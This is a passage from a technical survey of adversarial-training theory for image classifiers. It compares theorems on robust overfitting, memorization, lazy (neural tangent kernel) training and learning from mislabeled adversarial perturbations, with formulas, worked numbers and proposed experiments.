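| | Weak component | Radius relative to the signal | Where training attacks may act | Outcome |
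|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li (2024) | Weak feature shared by the class, plus sample-specific noise | Well below the strong feature, at least as large as the weak one | Every patch | Learns the strong feature |
| Li and Li (2025) | Sample-specific noise | Just short of the whole signal | Signal patch only | Memorizes every training example and fails on new data under attack |
| Lee and Chung | Sample-specific noise | A small fraction of the signal | Signal patch only | Robust if the network can represent every example's feature, otherwise memorizes and fails |
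| Wang and colleagues | Sample-specific noise | Up to the whole signal in training, a few percent of it at test time | Whole input | Memorizes wrong labels but stays robust to weak attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sample-specific noise | Up to a constant fraction of the signal | Every patch | Robust with enough examples and a strong enough signal |

In both papers where memorization ruins robustness, the training attack can change only the signal patch, while in the other three it can change the whole input. But the papers also differ in other assumptions, so this pattern alone does not explain the results.

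### The radius

With a cubic activation, an attacked example pushes a filter toward the signal with only $(1-\epsilon/\alpha)^3$ of the force of a clean one. If a network trains only on attacked examples, a larger radius therefore delays the signal. It does not delay memorization, as long as the attack leaves the noise patches alone. The time needed to memorize noise, divided by the time needed to learn the signal, was about $N\,\text{SNR}^3$ for the small radius in Lee and Chung's model. In general it is

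$$N\cdot\text{SNR}^3\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\Big)^3.$$

The network learns the signal before it can memorize if this number is well above 1, and memorizes first if it is well below 1. The last column below gives the number of training examples at which learning the signal and memorizing take the same time, for signal and noise patches of the same length.

| $\epsilon/\alpha$ | Signal left | Push left, $(1-\epsilon/\alpha)^3$ | Training examples needed |
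|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

If signal patches are twice as long as noise patches, the numbers in the last column fall eightfold.

Ignoring logarithms, the last two rows correspond to the theorem of Li and Li (2025) at $d = 100$ and $d = 10{,}000$. Their loss also includes clean examples, which give the signal a head start. Their simulation used a radius equal to the whole signal, which leaves nothing to learn robustly. With its other settings and a radius of $0.9\alpha$, the head start would lower the number of examples needed from 1,000 to a little under 200, still far more than the 20 they used. In the simulation of Li and Li (2024), the radius is $0.6\alpha$, the signal is twice as long as the noise, and each class has about 50 examples. The formula gives $50 \times 2^3 \times 0.4^3 \approx 26$, so the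 network should learn the strong feature long before it can memorize. For Lee and Chung's simulation, the formula gives about 285.

One could test this explanation by varying the radius and the number of examples together on patch data, with the attack confined to the signal patch in both training and testing. If the explanation is right, raising the radius from $0.5\alpha$ to $0.75\alpha$ should require eight times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test, varying the number of examples and the SNR at one radius, and found a boundary that followed $N\,\text{SNR}^2$. The power is 2 rather than 3 because their network has no cubic activation.

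Lee and Chung repeated their 60-network test on CIFAR-10 at five radii. As the radius increased from 2/255 to 10/255, the number of training images that all 60 networks classified correctly under attack fell from 36,654 to 18,357, while the number of unlearnable images rose. The change is gradual, whereas the formula predicts a fairly sharp switch. A gradual change would be expected if signal strength varies between images, so that each image has its own critical radius.

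### Whether the weak component recurs in new data

A weak feature that appears in a hundred training examples gets a hundred times as much training signal as noise that appears in one, and the feature also helps on new clean inputs. But a network that relies on either can fail on new data under attack, so robust test accuracy does not show which it has learned.

Robust training accuracy helps distinguish a network that relies on shared weak features from one that has memorized its attacked training examples. Both fail on new images under attack, but the network that relies on weak features also fails on the training images, because an attacker who can erase a shared feature from new images can erase it from those too. The widest CIFAR-10 network in Li and Li (2025) had 99.57% robust accuracy on training images and 50.08% on test images, a gap that reliance on shared weak features cannot produce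 by itself.

A simulation could cover the range between the two cases by drawing each class's noise patches from a fixed pool of vectors. The "noise" is a weak class feature if the pool has one vector, and practically sample-specific if the pool is far larger than the training set. For each pool size, measuring clean accuracy on new examples with the signal patch removed would show how much the network has learned from the pool that carries over to new data.

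In experiments on real images, Lee and Chung found that shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images left robust test accuracy unchanged, as if those images contained only sample-specific noise. But Lee and colleagues, also using real images, found that standard training on only the hardest images gives nearly the same clean accuracy as training on the easiest, so hard images must contain features that recur. Weak recurring features would explain both results. Standard training could use them, but in adversarial training the attack would erase them, and the network could then fit each image only through its individual details.

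None of the five theorems covers such images. The data in Li and Li (2024) come closest, since their weak patches contain both a shared feature and noise, but every example also has a strong feature. If a few examples lacked the strong feature, they would probably behave like Lee and Chung's unlearnable examples.

### What the training attack may change

Li and Li (2025) and Lee and Chung let the training attack change only the signal patch but define robust test error over attacks on every patch, which complicates both results.

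If the network in Li and Li (2025) had learned only the signal and memorized nothing, it would withstand any attack on the signal patch with a radius below $\alpha$, but it would still fail against an attacker who can change every patch. That attacker can halve the signal and write the other half, with the opposite sign, into a noise patch. The network's responses to the two patches then cancel, and the attack has an $\ell_2$ length of $\alpha/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71\alpha$, well below the theorem's radius. Failure against such attacks therefore doesn't prove memorization. The theorem is still informative because the trained network also fails when the attacker changes only the signal patch, and a network that had learned the signal well enough would not.

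In Lee and Chung's model, an unrestricted training attack might prevent memorization. In their simulation, the same small shifts that add a memorized patch to a new input could also cancel that patch in its own training example, so memorizing it would no longer help the network fit the attacked example. Relative to the noise in each coordinate, the attack radius is even larger in the theorem than in the simulation.

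Lee and Chung defend the restriction by arguing that a failure even in this idealized setting must come from the teacher's labels on features the student cannot represent. But the restriction also makes memorization easier, because the noise stays intact in every attacked training example, so it is unclear whether the restriction strengthens or weakens the result.

Memorization can survive an unrestricted attack if the noise is large enough. In Wang and colleagues' data, the noise vectors are longer than the training radius, so an attacker cannot erase them and the network can memorize even wrong labels. Photographs seem closer to this case, because large networks reach nearly 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even though PGD can change every pixel. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values is about a quarter of the full range, or about eight times the usual radius of 8/255,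 so most of an image's individual detail survives the attack.

A direct test would repeat Lee and Chung's simulation with training attacks on every patch. If memorization depends on restricting which patches are attacked, the network should stop fitting the unlearnable examples under attack, and robust test accuracy should recover. A similar experiment on photographs could confine the training attacks to the object's outline and then test with ordinary attacks. If the restriction matters there too, robust overfitting should get worse.

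### Whether the network can represent every robust feature

In Lee and Chung's model, a few examples have a robust feature that the network cannot represent, and memorizing these examples ruins the network's robustness. Wang and colleagues' data also include some mislabeled examples, which the network cannot fit using the signal. The network memorizes these too, but this does little harm.

The length of the noise can explain the difference. In Lee and Chung's simulation, the memorized noise patch has length 4, and an attacker who shifts all 100 coordinates of a patch by 0.5 produces a perturbation of length 5. This is enough to add the equivalent of the whole noise patch to a new input. In Wang and colleagues' simulation with $d = 1{,}000$, the attack has length 0.5 and the noise vectors have length of about 32, so the attacker can add less than 2% of a noise vector. Examples that the network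 cannot learn robustly lead it to memorize, but the harm depends on the attack radius relative to the length of the noise.

The same reasoning may explain why Lee and colleagues gained so little robust accuracy by removing hard images from CIFAR-10. If most of an image's detail is too large for an attacker to erase, it is also too large to copy into another image. One could test this in Lee and Chung's simulation by making the noise longer while keeping the unlearnable examples and the radius, and using enough training examples that the network still learns the signal first. The network should still memorize but become robust on new data.

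It is harder to show that real networks fail on some images because they cannot represent the right features. Lee and Chung's main evidence is that larger networks leave fewer images unlearnable, but memorization could also explain this. As on CIFAR-10, the number of unlearnable images falls with larger networks on CIFAR-100, from 14,727 for MobileNet-V2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a PreActResNet-18 leaves 25,391 of the 100,000 training images unlearnable.

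They also tried to see what a ResNet-18 had extracted from individual images. They started from random pixels and adjusted them over 5,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the attacked original. This produced recognizable objects for learnable images, but mostly noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones. The result agrees with their explanation, but it would also occur if the network could represent the robust feature and the attack had overpowered it.

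A better test would train a larger network without the images that a small network cannot learn. If the larger network can represent the robust features of those images, it should classify some of the images correctly under attack. If it only has more room to memorize, it should fail on nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with held-out images. The 0% robust accuracy on the hardest images suggests memorization, although it is partly due to how they selected those images.

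### How attacks and weight updates alternate

Adversarial training can also fail without memorization, because of the way the attacker and the classifier take turns. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a game between an attacker and a linear classifier. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the classifier then switches to the best weights for the perturbed data. The features are independent within a class. Feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ and counts as non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$.

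For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation is $-y\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which shifts every example of a class by the same amount. Suppose a non-robust feature has mean $\mu = 0.01$ for the positive class, and $\epsilon = 0.02$. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.01, so the classifier's best response is a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attack moves the mean to 0.03, so the best response is a positive or zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on such features in every round and its weights never converge.

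Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. The classifier has the same weights in every equilibrium, and it gives no weight to the non-robust features. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly $\mu_i$ instead of the full radius, so that the feature's mean is zero in both classes and the classifier gains nothing by using it.

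In one simulation, a single robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features had a mean of 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A second method inserted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimized the result directly, so that the attack changed with the weights at every step. It reached 70% clean and robust accuracy, the most that the robust feature allows. The alternating classifier had no robust accuracy because it relied on the non-robust features, which recur in new data.

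The number of weight updates between attacks seems to decide between robust learning and memorization. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST at radius 64/255. With one gradient step per attack, both methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. The tie at one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising, follows from the formulas, because both methods use the same gradient if the attacker recomputes the perturbation after every step.

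Li and Li (2024) update the weights by one small step after each attack, and their attack stops growing once it has removed the weak feature. The weak patches then contain nothing the network can use, similar to the equilibrium Balcan and colleagues describe. Ordinary PGD training also finds a new attack before each weight update, so endless alternation is an unlikely cause of robust overfitting.

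The form of the attack could still matter. If the simulation in Li and Li (2024) used a radius of 1.5 instead of 1.2 and a single sign step of full size, each weak patch would go from 1 to −0.5. Filters that started out pointing against the weak feature would then respond to the flipped patch. The growth coefficient of this reversed feature would be $15 \times 0.5^3 \approx 1.9$, compared with $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for the strong feature, so the network should learn the reversed feature first. A multi-step attack could avoid this by stopping when the weak patches are near zero. Running the simulation with a single sign step, with PGD and with the original attack would show how much the convergence result depends on the attack.

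## Whether networks that barely move from initialization can explain robustness

In Li and Li's theorems, training turns the hidden weights toward features or toward noise. An older body of theory instead assumes that the network is so wide that no weight has to move far from its random start. In this lazy regime, theorists can prove that adversarial training fits the attacked training examples, and they can derive a formula for how it proceeds, even for deep networks. They have also proved that many lazily trained networks are easy to attack.

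### A network that is linear in its weights

Take a two-layer network with $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_s, x\rangle),$$

where inputs have length 1, each $a_s$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and each $w_s$ starts as a Gaussian vector of length about $\sqrt d$. If every $w_s$ moves by $C/\sqrt m$, each neuron changes the output by at most $C/m$, so all of them together can change it by $C$. That can be enough to fit the labels. But with $d = 784$, $m = 100{,}000$ and $C = 10$, each weight vector has length 28 and moves by only 0.03, or about 0.1% of its length.

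For such small movements, a first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the network well:

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x),\ \theta - \theta_0\rangle.$$

This is linear in the weights $\theta$, though not in the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)$ is a list of features fixed by the random initialization, and training only changes how much each one contributes. In the example above, the alignment of a neuron with any direction $u$ starts at around 1 and changes by at most 0.03, so no neuron can turn toward a feature of the data.

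The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such feature lists,

$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x),\ \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x')\rangle.$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random initialization and stays constant during training. Gradient descent on the squared loss then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input from the training values of inputs that are similar under the kernel.

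### Fitting the attacked training examples

Because the network is nearly linear in its weights, a convex loss is nearly convex in them too, and gradient descent should find its minimum. Adversarial training complicates this because the attack changes the loss at every step. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, dealt with this by treating the attack as an opponent who may pick a new loss in every round. If $L_t$ is the loss on the examples as attacked at step $t$, a standard bound from online learning gives

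$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_t(W_t) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_t(W^*) + \frac{R^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

for any fixed weights $W^*$ at distance $R$ from the start, where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ bounds the length of the gradient. With the best step size, the last two terms add up to $RG/\sqrt T$, so training comes within $\tau$ of $W^*$ after about $R^2G^2/\tau^2$ steps. No attack can give $W^*$ more than its worst-case loss. If some network near the start fits the training examples robustly, adversarial training therefore finds one that does almost as well against the attack used in training.

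Gao and colleagues assume that some function built from the tangent kernel fits every training example under every allowed perturbation. Kernels that can approximate any continuous function satisfy this assumption, but the network may have to be enormous. In the one case they worked out in full, the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

They also gave an early proof that robust memorization takes more capacity than ordinary memorization. A family of classifiers that can robustly fit any labels on any $N$ well-separated inputs must have a VC dimension of at least order $Nd$, compared with order $N\log N$ for ordinary fitting.

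Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the assumption with a construction that needs only polynomial width on well-separated data. Their robust function is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, q(\langle x_i, x\rangle),$$

where the polynomial $q$ is close to 1 if $x$ is within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of $x_i$, and close to 0 if $x$ is near another training example. They show that a network close to its random start can imitate $f^*$ on every possible input at once, which matters because an attacker can choose the input.

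The required width is polynomial in $d$ and in $(N/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma = s(s - 2\epsilon)$ and $s$ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. For random inputs of length 1 in this setup, $s$ is about 1.22, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$, $N = 50{,}000$ examples and a target loss of $\tau = 0.1$, $(N/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is about 14,000. If the two closest inputs were 0.37 apart, it would be about $10^{57}$. Among 500 sampled CIFAR-10 images, very few were close to another training image.

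The function $f^*$ is a smooth version of the classifier that memorizes its training set by assigning each training point's label to a ball around that point. The theorem holds for any labels, including random ones, so neither convergence result can guarantee robustness on new data.

### Why long training could lose its benefit

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, used the tangent kernel to ask why robustness declines late in adversarial training. Their networks are fully connected and can have any number of layers. Under standard training with the squared loss, the average prediction of an infinitely wide network at time $t$ is

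$$f_t(x) = k(x)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt}\big)\,y,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training examples, $k(x)$ those between $x$ and the training examples, and $y$ the labels.

To get a similar formula for adversarial training, they replace the fixed perturbation radius with an attack that climbs the gradient for a fixed time $S$ at an adjustable speed $\eta_i(t)$. In their linearized model, the error on example $i$ grows during the attack at a rate proportional to itself. The attack therefore multiplies the error by $\exp(\kappa_i\eta_i S)$, where $\kappa_i$ is the squared slope of the initial network at that example. A larger error pushes the weights harder, as if the example had its own clock and the attack made it run faster. The formula stays the same, except that a diagonal matrix with entries

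$$T_i(t) = \int_0^t \exp\big(\kappa_i\,\eta_i(u)\,S\big)\,du$$

replaces $t$.

In this model, adversarial training only changes how quickly the network fits each example. Suppose two examples don't affect each other, each has a kernel value of 1, and the attack triples the rate at which the network fits the second. At time 1 the network has fitted 63% of the first label and 95% of the second. At time 10 it has fitted more than 99.99% of both. Once training has run long enough for every example, the exponential vanishes and the prediction is $k(x)K^{-1}y$, the same as after standard training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. It would also explain why early stopping helps.

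The attack's perturbation in this model is proportional to the remaining error, so it vanishes as the network fits the example unless the attack's speed rises to compensate. By contrast, PGD at a fixed radius can still perturb a fitted example by the full amount. The model also takes the direction of the attack from the initial network, so the attack does not adapt to what the network has learned.

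Real networks do not show complete degeneration. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy was still 48.6% at the end of training. Fu and Wang's infinitely wide convolutional networks, without any adversarial training, had robust accuracy between 1.3% and 3.5% at the same perturbation radius.

Fu and Wang also chose the clock readings directly. They built infinitely wide networks from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and adjusted the readings to lower the loss on 2,000 other images under PGD attack. The table gives robust test accuracy at radius 8/255. Every method used 12,000 images in total.

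| Network | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, standard training | Infinite width, adjusted clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

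Fixed features thus allow some robustness if the network fits some examples less fully than others. But the comparison with finite networks is weak, because several of the finite networks had the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, give a different explanation that keeps the radius fixed during training. They study kernel regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the function, and let both $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ become small. A small $\ell_2$ attack then raises the squared loss on example $i$ to about

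$$\big(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2.$$

With almost no penalty, a flexible function can bring this to zero by fitting every training value exactly and having zero slope at every training input. With a penalty much larger than $\epsilon^2$, the result is close to ordinary kernel regression. (The paper's list of special cases has these two ends reversed, but this is what its formula implies.)

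A function that is flat at every training input has to be steeper somewhere else. For example, a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ has a slope of 1 throughout, while the cubic $3x^2 - 2x^3$, which connects the same points but is flat at both, has a slope of 1.5 in the middle. In the cases that Zhang and Li analyze, adversarial training without enough regularization gives a larger test error and a larger maximum slope than ordinary kernel regression. With a suitable penalty, it makes both smaller. This fits the measurements of Li and Li (2025) on CIFAR-10, where the loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images. Flat spots at the training inputs seem a more plausible cause of robust overfitting than an attack that gradually vanishes.

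### Small attacks on lazily trained networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that the two-layer ReLU network above is easy to attack if no weight vector has moved more than $C/\sqrt m$ from initialization. A single gradient step on the input, of $\ell_2$ length of order $1/\sqrt d$, changes the sign of the network's output. For any data on the unit sphere, robust error at about this radius is at least 90% with high probability. The result holds for all weights within that distance of initialization at once, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves them further.

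The proof shows that the network's output is much smaller than its slope with respect to the input. The output is of constant order because the random initialization contributes a random sum of order 1 and training adds at most $C$. The slope is larger because about half the neurons are active, and their weight vectors add up with random signs to a vector of length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about 20 for $d = 784$. If the output is 2 and the slope stays near 20, a step of length 0.1 brings the output to zero. Training can't remove this slope, since only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons can switch on or off. The slope also stays nearly constant along the attack, provided the width $m$ lies between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants.

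If we ignore constants, no width satisfies both limits at image-sized dimensions, and some widths do only from about 3 million dimensions up. In experiments, the effect also appears at much smaller dimensions. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with images scaled to between 25 and 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector moved too far. Clean test error was below 1%, and the perturbation needed to change a prediction shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

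The next experiments used PGD adversarial training and pulled the weights back within the allowed distance after every step. With 1,000 neurons and $C = 10$, the networks withstood attacks shorter than about $5/\sqrt d$, and robust accuracy fell to zero just above that. For full-size images of length 1, this threshold is about 0.18. At a radius of 0.2, allowing weights to move slightly more than $25/\sqrt m$ was enough for complete robustness against PGD. With 1,000 neurons, that distance is 0.79, or about 3% of a weight vector's initial length. On this easy task, a network can thus become robust when its weights move further than the theorem allows but still stay close to initialization.

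### How both kinds of theorem can be true

Wang and colleagues suggest that their result may contradict Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust function exists. The two results seem compatible, because they allow different amounts of movement from initialization. In the theorem on attacks, $C$ stays constant as the dimension grows. Gao and colleagues allow a distance $R$ that may depend on the data and the dimension, and $R$ may have to be very large.

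Gao and colleagues also initialize their networks differently, pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output sign, so the initial output and its slope are exactly zero for every input. Wang and colleagues' proof relies on a large random initial slope, so it does not apply to these networks.

Zhang and colleagues start from a nonzero random function that is small compared with what the network learns. In Wang and colleagues' units, each weight vector may move a distance of order $R/m^{1/6}$ rather than $C/m^{1/2}$. With a million neurons, this is a hundred times as far, even before counting $R$. The learned part of the output can then be much larger than the random part, so an attack on the random part no longer determines the prediction.

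The vulnerability in Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore comes from the random starting function, which training barely changes. A lazily trained network that starts at zero avoids this problem, but can still be vulnerable if the training labels are noisy. Hao and Zhang extend their result on fitting noise in linear regression to the tangent approximation of a two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained to fit every training value exactly. The width has to grow faster than the square of the input dimension. In their worked example, the lower bound on the error under attack grows only as $N^{1/5}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so raising the bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many examples.

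The definition of noise also includes any part of the true function that the tangent model can't represent, so the same problem can arise even with clean labels if the fixed features don't suit the task. A network that learned better features would have less of this noise to fit.

### The same task with fixed and learned features

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) compare standard training with and without feature learning. The target is a quadratic function $x^\top Bx$ of Gaussian inputs, minus its mean, learned from unlimited training data. They measure sensitivity to attack by the network's mean squared slope divided by the target's.

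Suppose that the target depends on only one direction and the network has half as many neurons as the input has dimensions. Their formulas then give these shares of the target's variance that each network fails to learn:

| What training changes | Share not learned |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights, with no limit on movement | 0% |
| Hidden weights, in the tangent approximation | 25% |
| Output weights only, with random hidden weights | About 100% |

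A network that learns nothing is the least sensitive, because its output is constant. Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between test error and robustness. In their setting, the mean squared slope of any centered quadratic function is twice its mean square. A best fit that misses part of the target's variance therefore misses the same share of its mean squared slope. The low sensitivity of the other networks shows only that they have learned less.

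They also report that keeping the initial random function makes the tangent model more sensitive without changing its test error. Both can't be true for a network wide enough to learn the target, because a quadratic function with no test error has exactly the target's slope. The trainable part of their tangent model can represent the initial function, so training with unlimited data should cancel that function. With limited data, some of the initial function could remain between the training examples and make the network easier to attack. The limit on movement in Wang and colleagues' theorem also prevents training from cancelling the initial function.

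Measurements of the kernel in trained networks also suggest that robustness depends on learned features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the tangent kernel's eigenvectors to separate robust from non-robust features, so a fixed kernel can contain both. Loo and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of finite networks and found that adversarial training quickly changes it into one that encodes robust features. A classifier built on the new kernel stays robust even if its later training is standard. The lazy approximation holds the kernel fixed at its random initialization, so it misses the part of training that produces most of the robustness.

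The approximation may still be useful later in training, once the kernel has settled. If the degeneration Fu and Wang describe happened at that stage, the network would approach the result of standard training on robust features. It would lose only some of its robustness, which is closer to what Rice and colleagues observed than a return to an ordinary network would be.

### Learning the directions first, and exact dynamics

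Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) show in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* that a network can learn robust features without adversarial training. In a multi-index model, the target depends on the input only through a few unknown directions. Standard training of the first layer finds these directions, and adversarial training of the second layer alone then makes the network robust. The result concerns $\ell_2$ attacks and the squared loss, and assumes that the relevant directions are statistically independent of all the others.

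The assumption that the other directions are independent of the relevant ones explains the contrast with Li and Li (2024), where standard training learns the wrong features. Under this assumption, the other directions contain no information about the target, so there is no weak but predictive feature for standard training to learn instead. In the patch model, adversarial training of the second layer alone would come too late, because the first layer has barely learned the strong feature.

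Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks adversarial training exactly in models that learn a single direction $w$. Each step uses a new example from a mixture of two Gaussian classes. As the dimension grows, the random learning curve approaches the solution of a system of differential equations, even for large step sizes.

The case of least squares with one Gaussian class shows what the attack does. If $r$ is the root-mean-square error, which we take to be Gaussian with mean zero, the average loss under an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ is

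$$\tfrac12\Big(r^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\epsilon\, r\,\|w\| + \epsilon^2\|w\|^2\Big).$$

Differentiating this gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1 + 0.8\,\epsilon\|w\|/r$, plus a term that shrinks the weights toward zero with strength $\epsilon^2 + 0.8\,\epsilon r/\|w\|$. Adversarial training therefore acts like standard training with a step size and ridge penalty that change over time. Sabelli proves this equivalence for how the risk evolves, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the limiting penalty.

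The penalty never falls below $\epsilon^2$, so the benefit of adversarial training does not fade, unlike in Fu and Wang's model. The attack keeps its full size, and training uses new examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorize. However, the attack makes convergence harder. In standard least squares without noise, every example's gradient is zero at the solution. Under attack, individual gradients remain nonzero even at the best weights, so a single step can overshoot. Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress toward the solution.

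## Why training on mislabeled adversarial examples works

In the patch model, standard training relies on weak features that an attacker can replace but that still help to classify new inputs. The best-known evidence that photographs contain such features is that a network trained only on mislabeled adversarial examples can classify ordinary photographs correctly. Theorists have since proved that this can happen in two-layer networks. Their formulas also imply that the most successful version of the experiment, which uses random labels, would work with strong features as well as weak ones.

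### The mislabeling experiment

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD to perturb the image so that the network would assign it to that class. The $\ell_2$ radius was 0.5, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2 steps out of 255. They then labeled the perturbed image with its target class, so an image that still looked like a cat might have the label "ship". Finally, they trained another network from scratch on these images, without further attacks, and tested it on clean, correctly labeled photographs. Later papers call this procedure perturbation learning.

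The experiment used two kinds of target labels. Random targets make the visible content of an image useless for predicting its label. Fixed targets shift every class to the next one on the list, so every cat is labeled "deer". The visible content then predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned from it would classify clean cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong.

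| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The ImageNet data consist of nine groups of animals, and the radius for these data was 3. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features of the target class, and that these features alone are enough to classify many new images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

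The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks use the same non-robust features.

### A boundary with two terms

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that perturbation learning can work. They study two classes and a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(z, \gamma z)$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The network has no biases, its output weights are fixed, and gradient flow trains it for infinite time. The $N$ training inputs must be nearly perpendicular. If they all have length $\sqrt d$, no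 two may have an inner product above $\gamma^3 d/(3N)$. Meeting this severe condition takes roughly 80 million dimensions for 100 inputs of random $\pm1$ values and $\gamma = 0.5$.

For such data, Frei, Vardi and others had already proved that the trained network has a linear decision boundary, although the network itself is not linear. Its prediction at an input $z$ is the sign of

$$\langle w, z\rangle, \qquad w = \sum_{n=1}^N \lambda_n y_n x_n,$$

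where the coefficients $\lambda_n$ are positive and within a constant factor of one another. The best way to push any input toward a target label $t_n = \pm1$ is therefore to move it along $w$:

$$\delta_n = \epsilon\, t_n \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

Every perturbation is the same weighted sum of the training inputs, apart from its sign. It contains a little of every training example, even though it may look like noise.

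A second network now trains on the inputs $x_n + \delta_n$ with labels $t_n$. If these inputs are still nearly perpendicular, the second network also has a linear boundary, with new coefficients $\lambda'_n$. Substituting $\delta_n$ into the formula multiplies each perturbation by its label a second time. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, the signs disappear and all the perturbations push the boundary the same way. After division by the sum of the coefficients, the second network's prediction is the sign of

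$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{from the mislabeled inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\epsilon\,\frac{\langle w, z\rangle}{\|w\|}}_{\text{from the perturbations}}.$$

The perturbation term always has the same sign as the first network's prediction, so the second network makes the same prediction wherever this term is larger than the other term.

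### When the perturbations win

When the targets are random, the contributions of the mislabeled inputs point in random directions and largely cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. The table shows how the two terms grow when $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, the largest order the theorem allows.

| Test input | Targets | Mislabeled-input term | Perturbation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly similar to many training inputs | Random | $d/N$ | $d/\sqrt N$ |
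| Slightly similar to many training inputs | Dependent on the class | $d/\sqrt N$ | $d/\sqrt N$ |
| Copy of one training input | Random | $d/N$ | $d/N$ |

In the first row, the perturbation term is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt N$, which is 100 for 10,000 training examples. The last row covers the exception, inputs that closely resemble one or a few training inputs without being slightly similar to many others. For these inputs, both terms grow at the same rate and the networks may disagree, because the second network has fitted nearly the same input with a random label. Kumano and colleagues point out that test sets rarely contain near copies of training images, so the exception should matter little for test accuracy.

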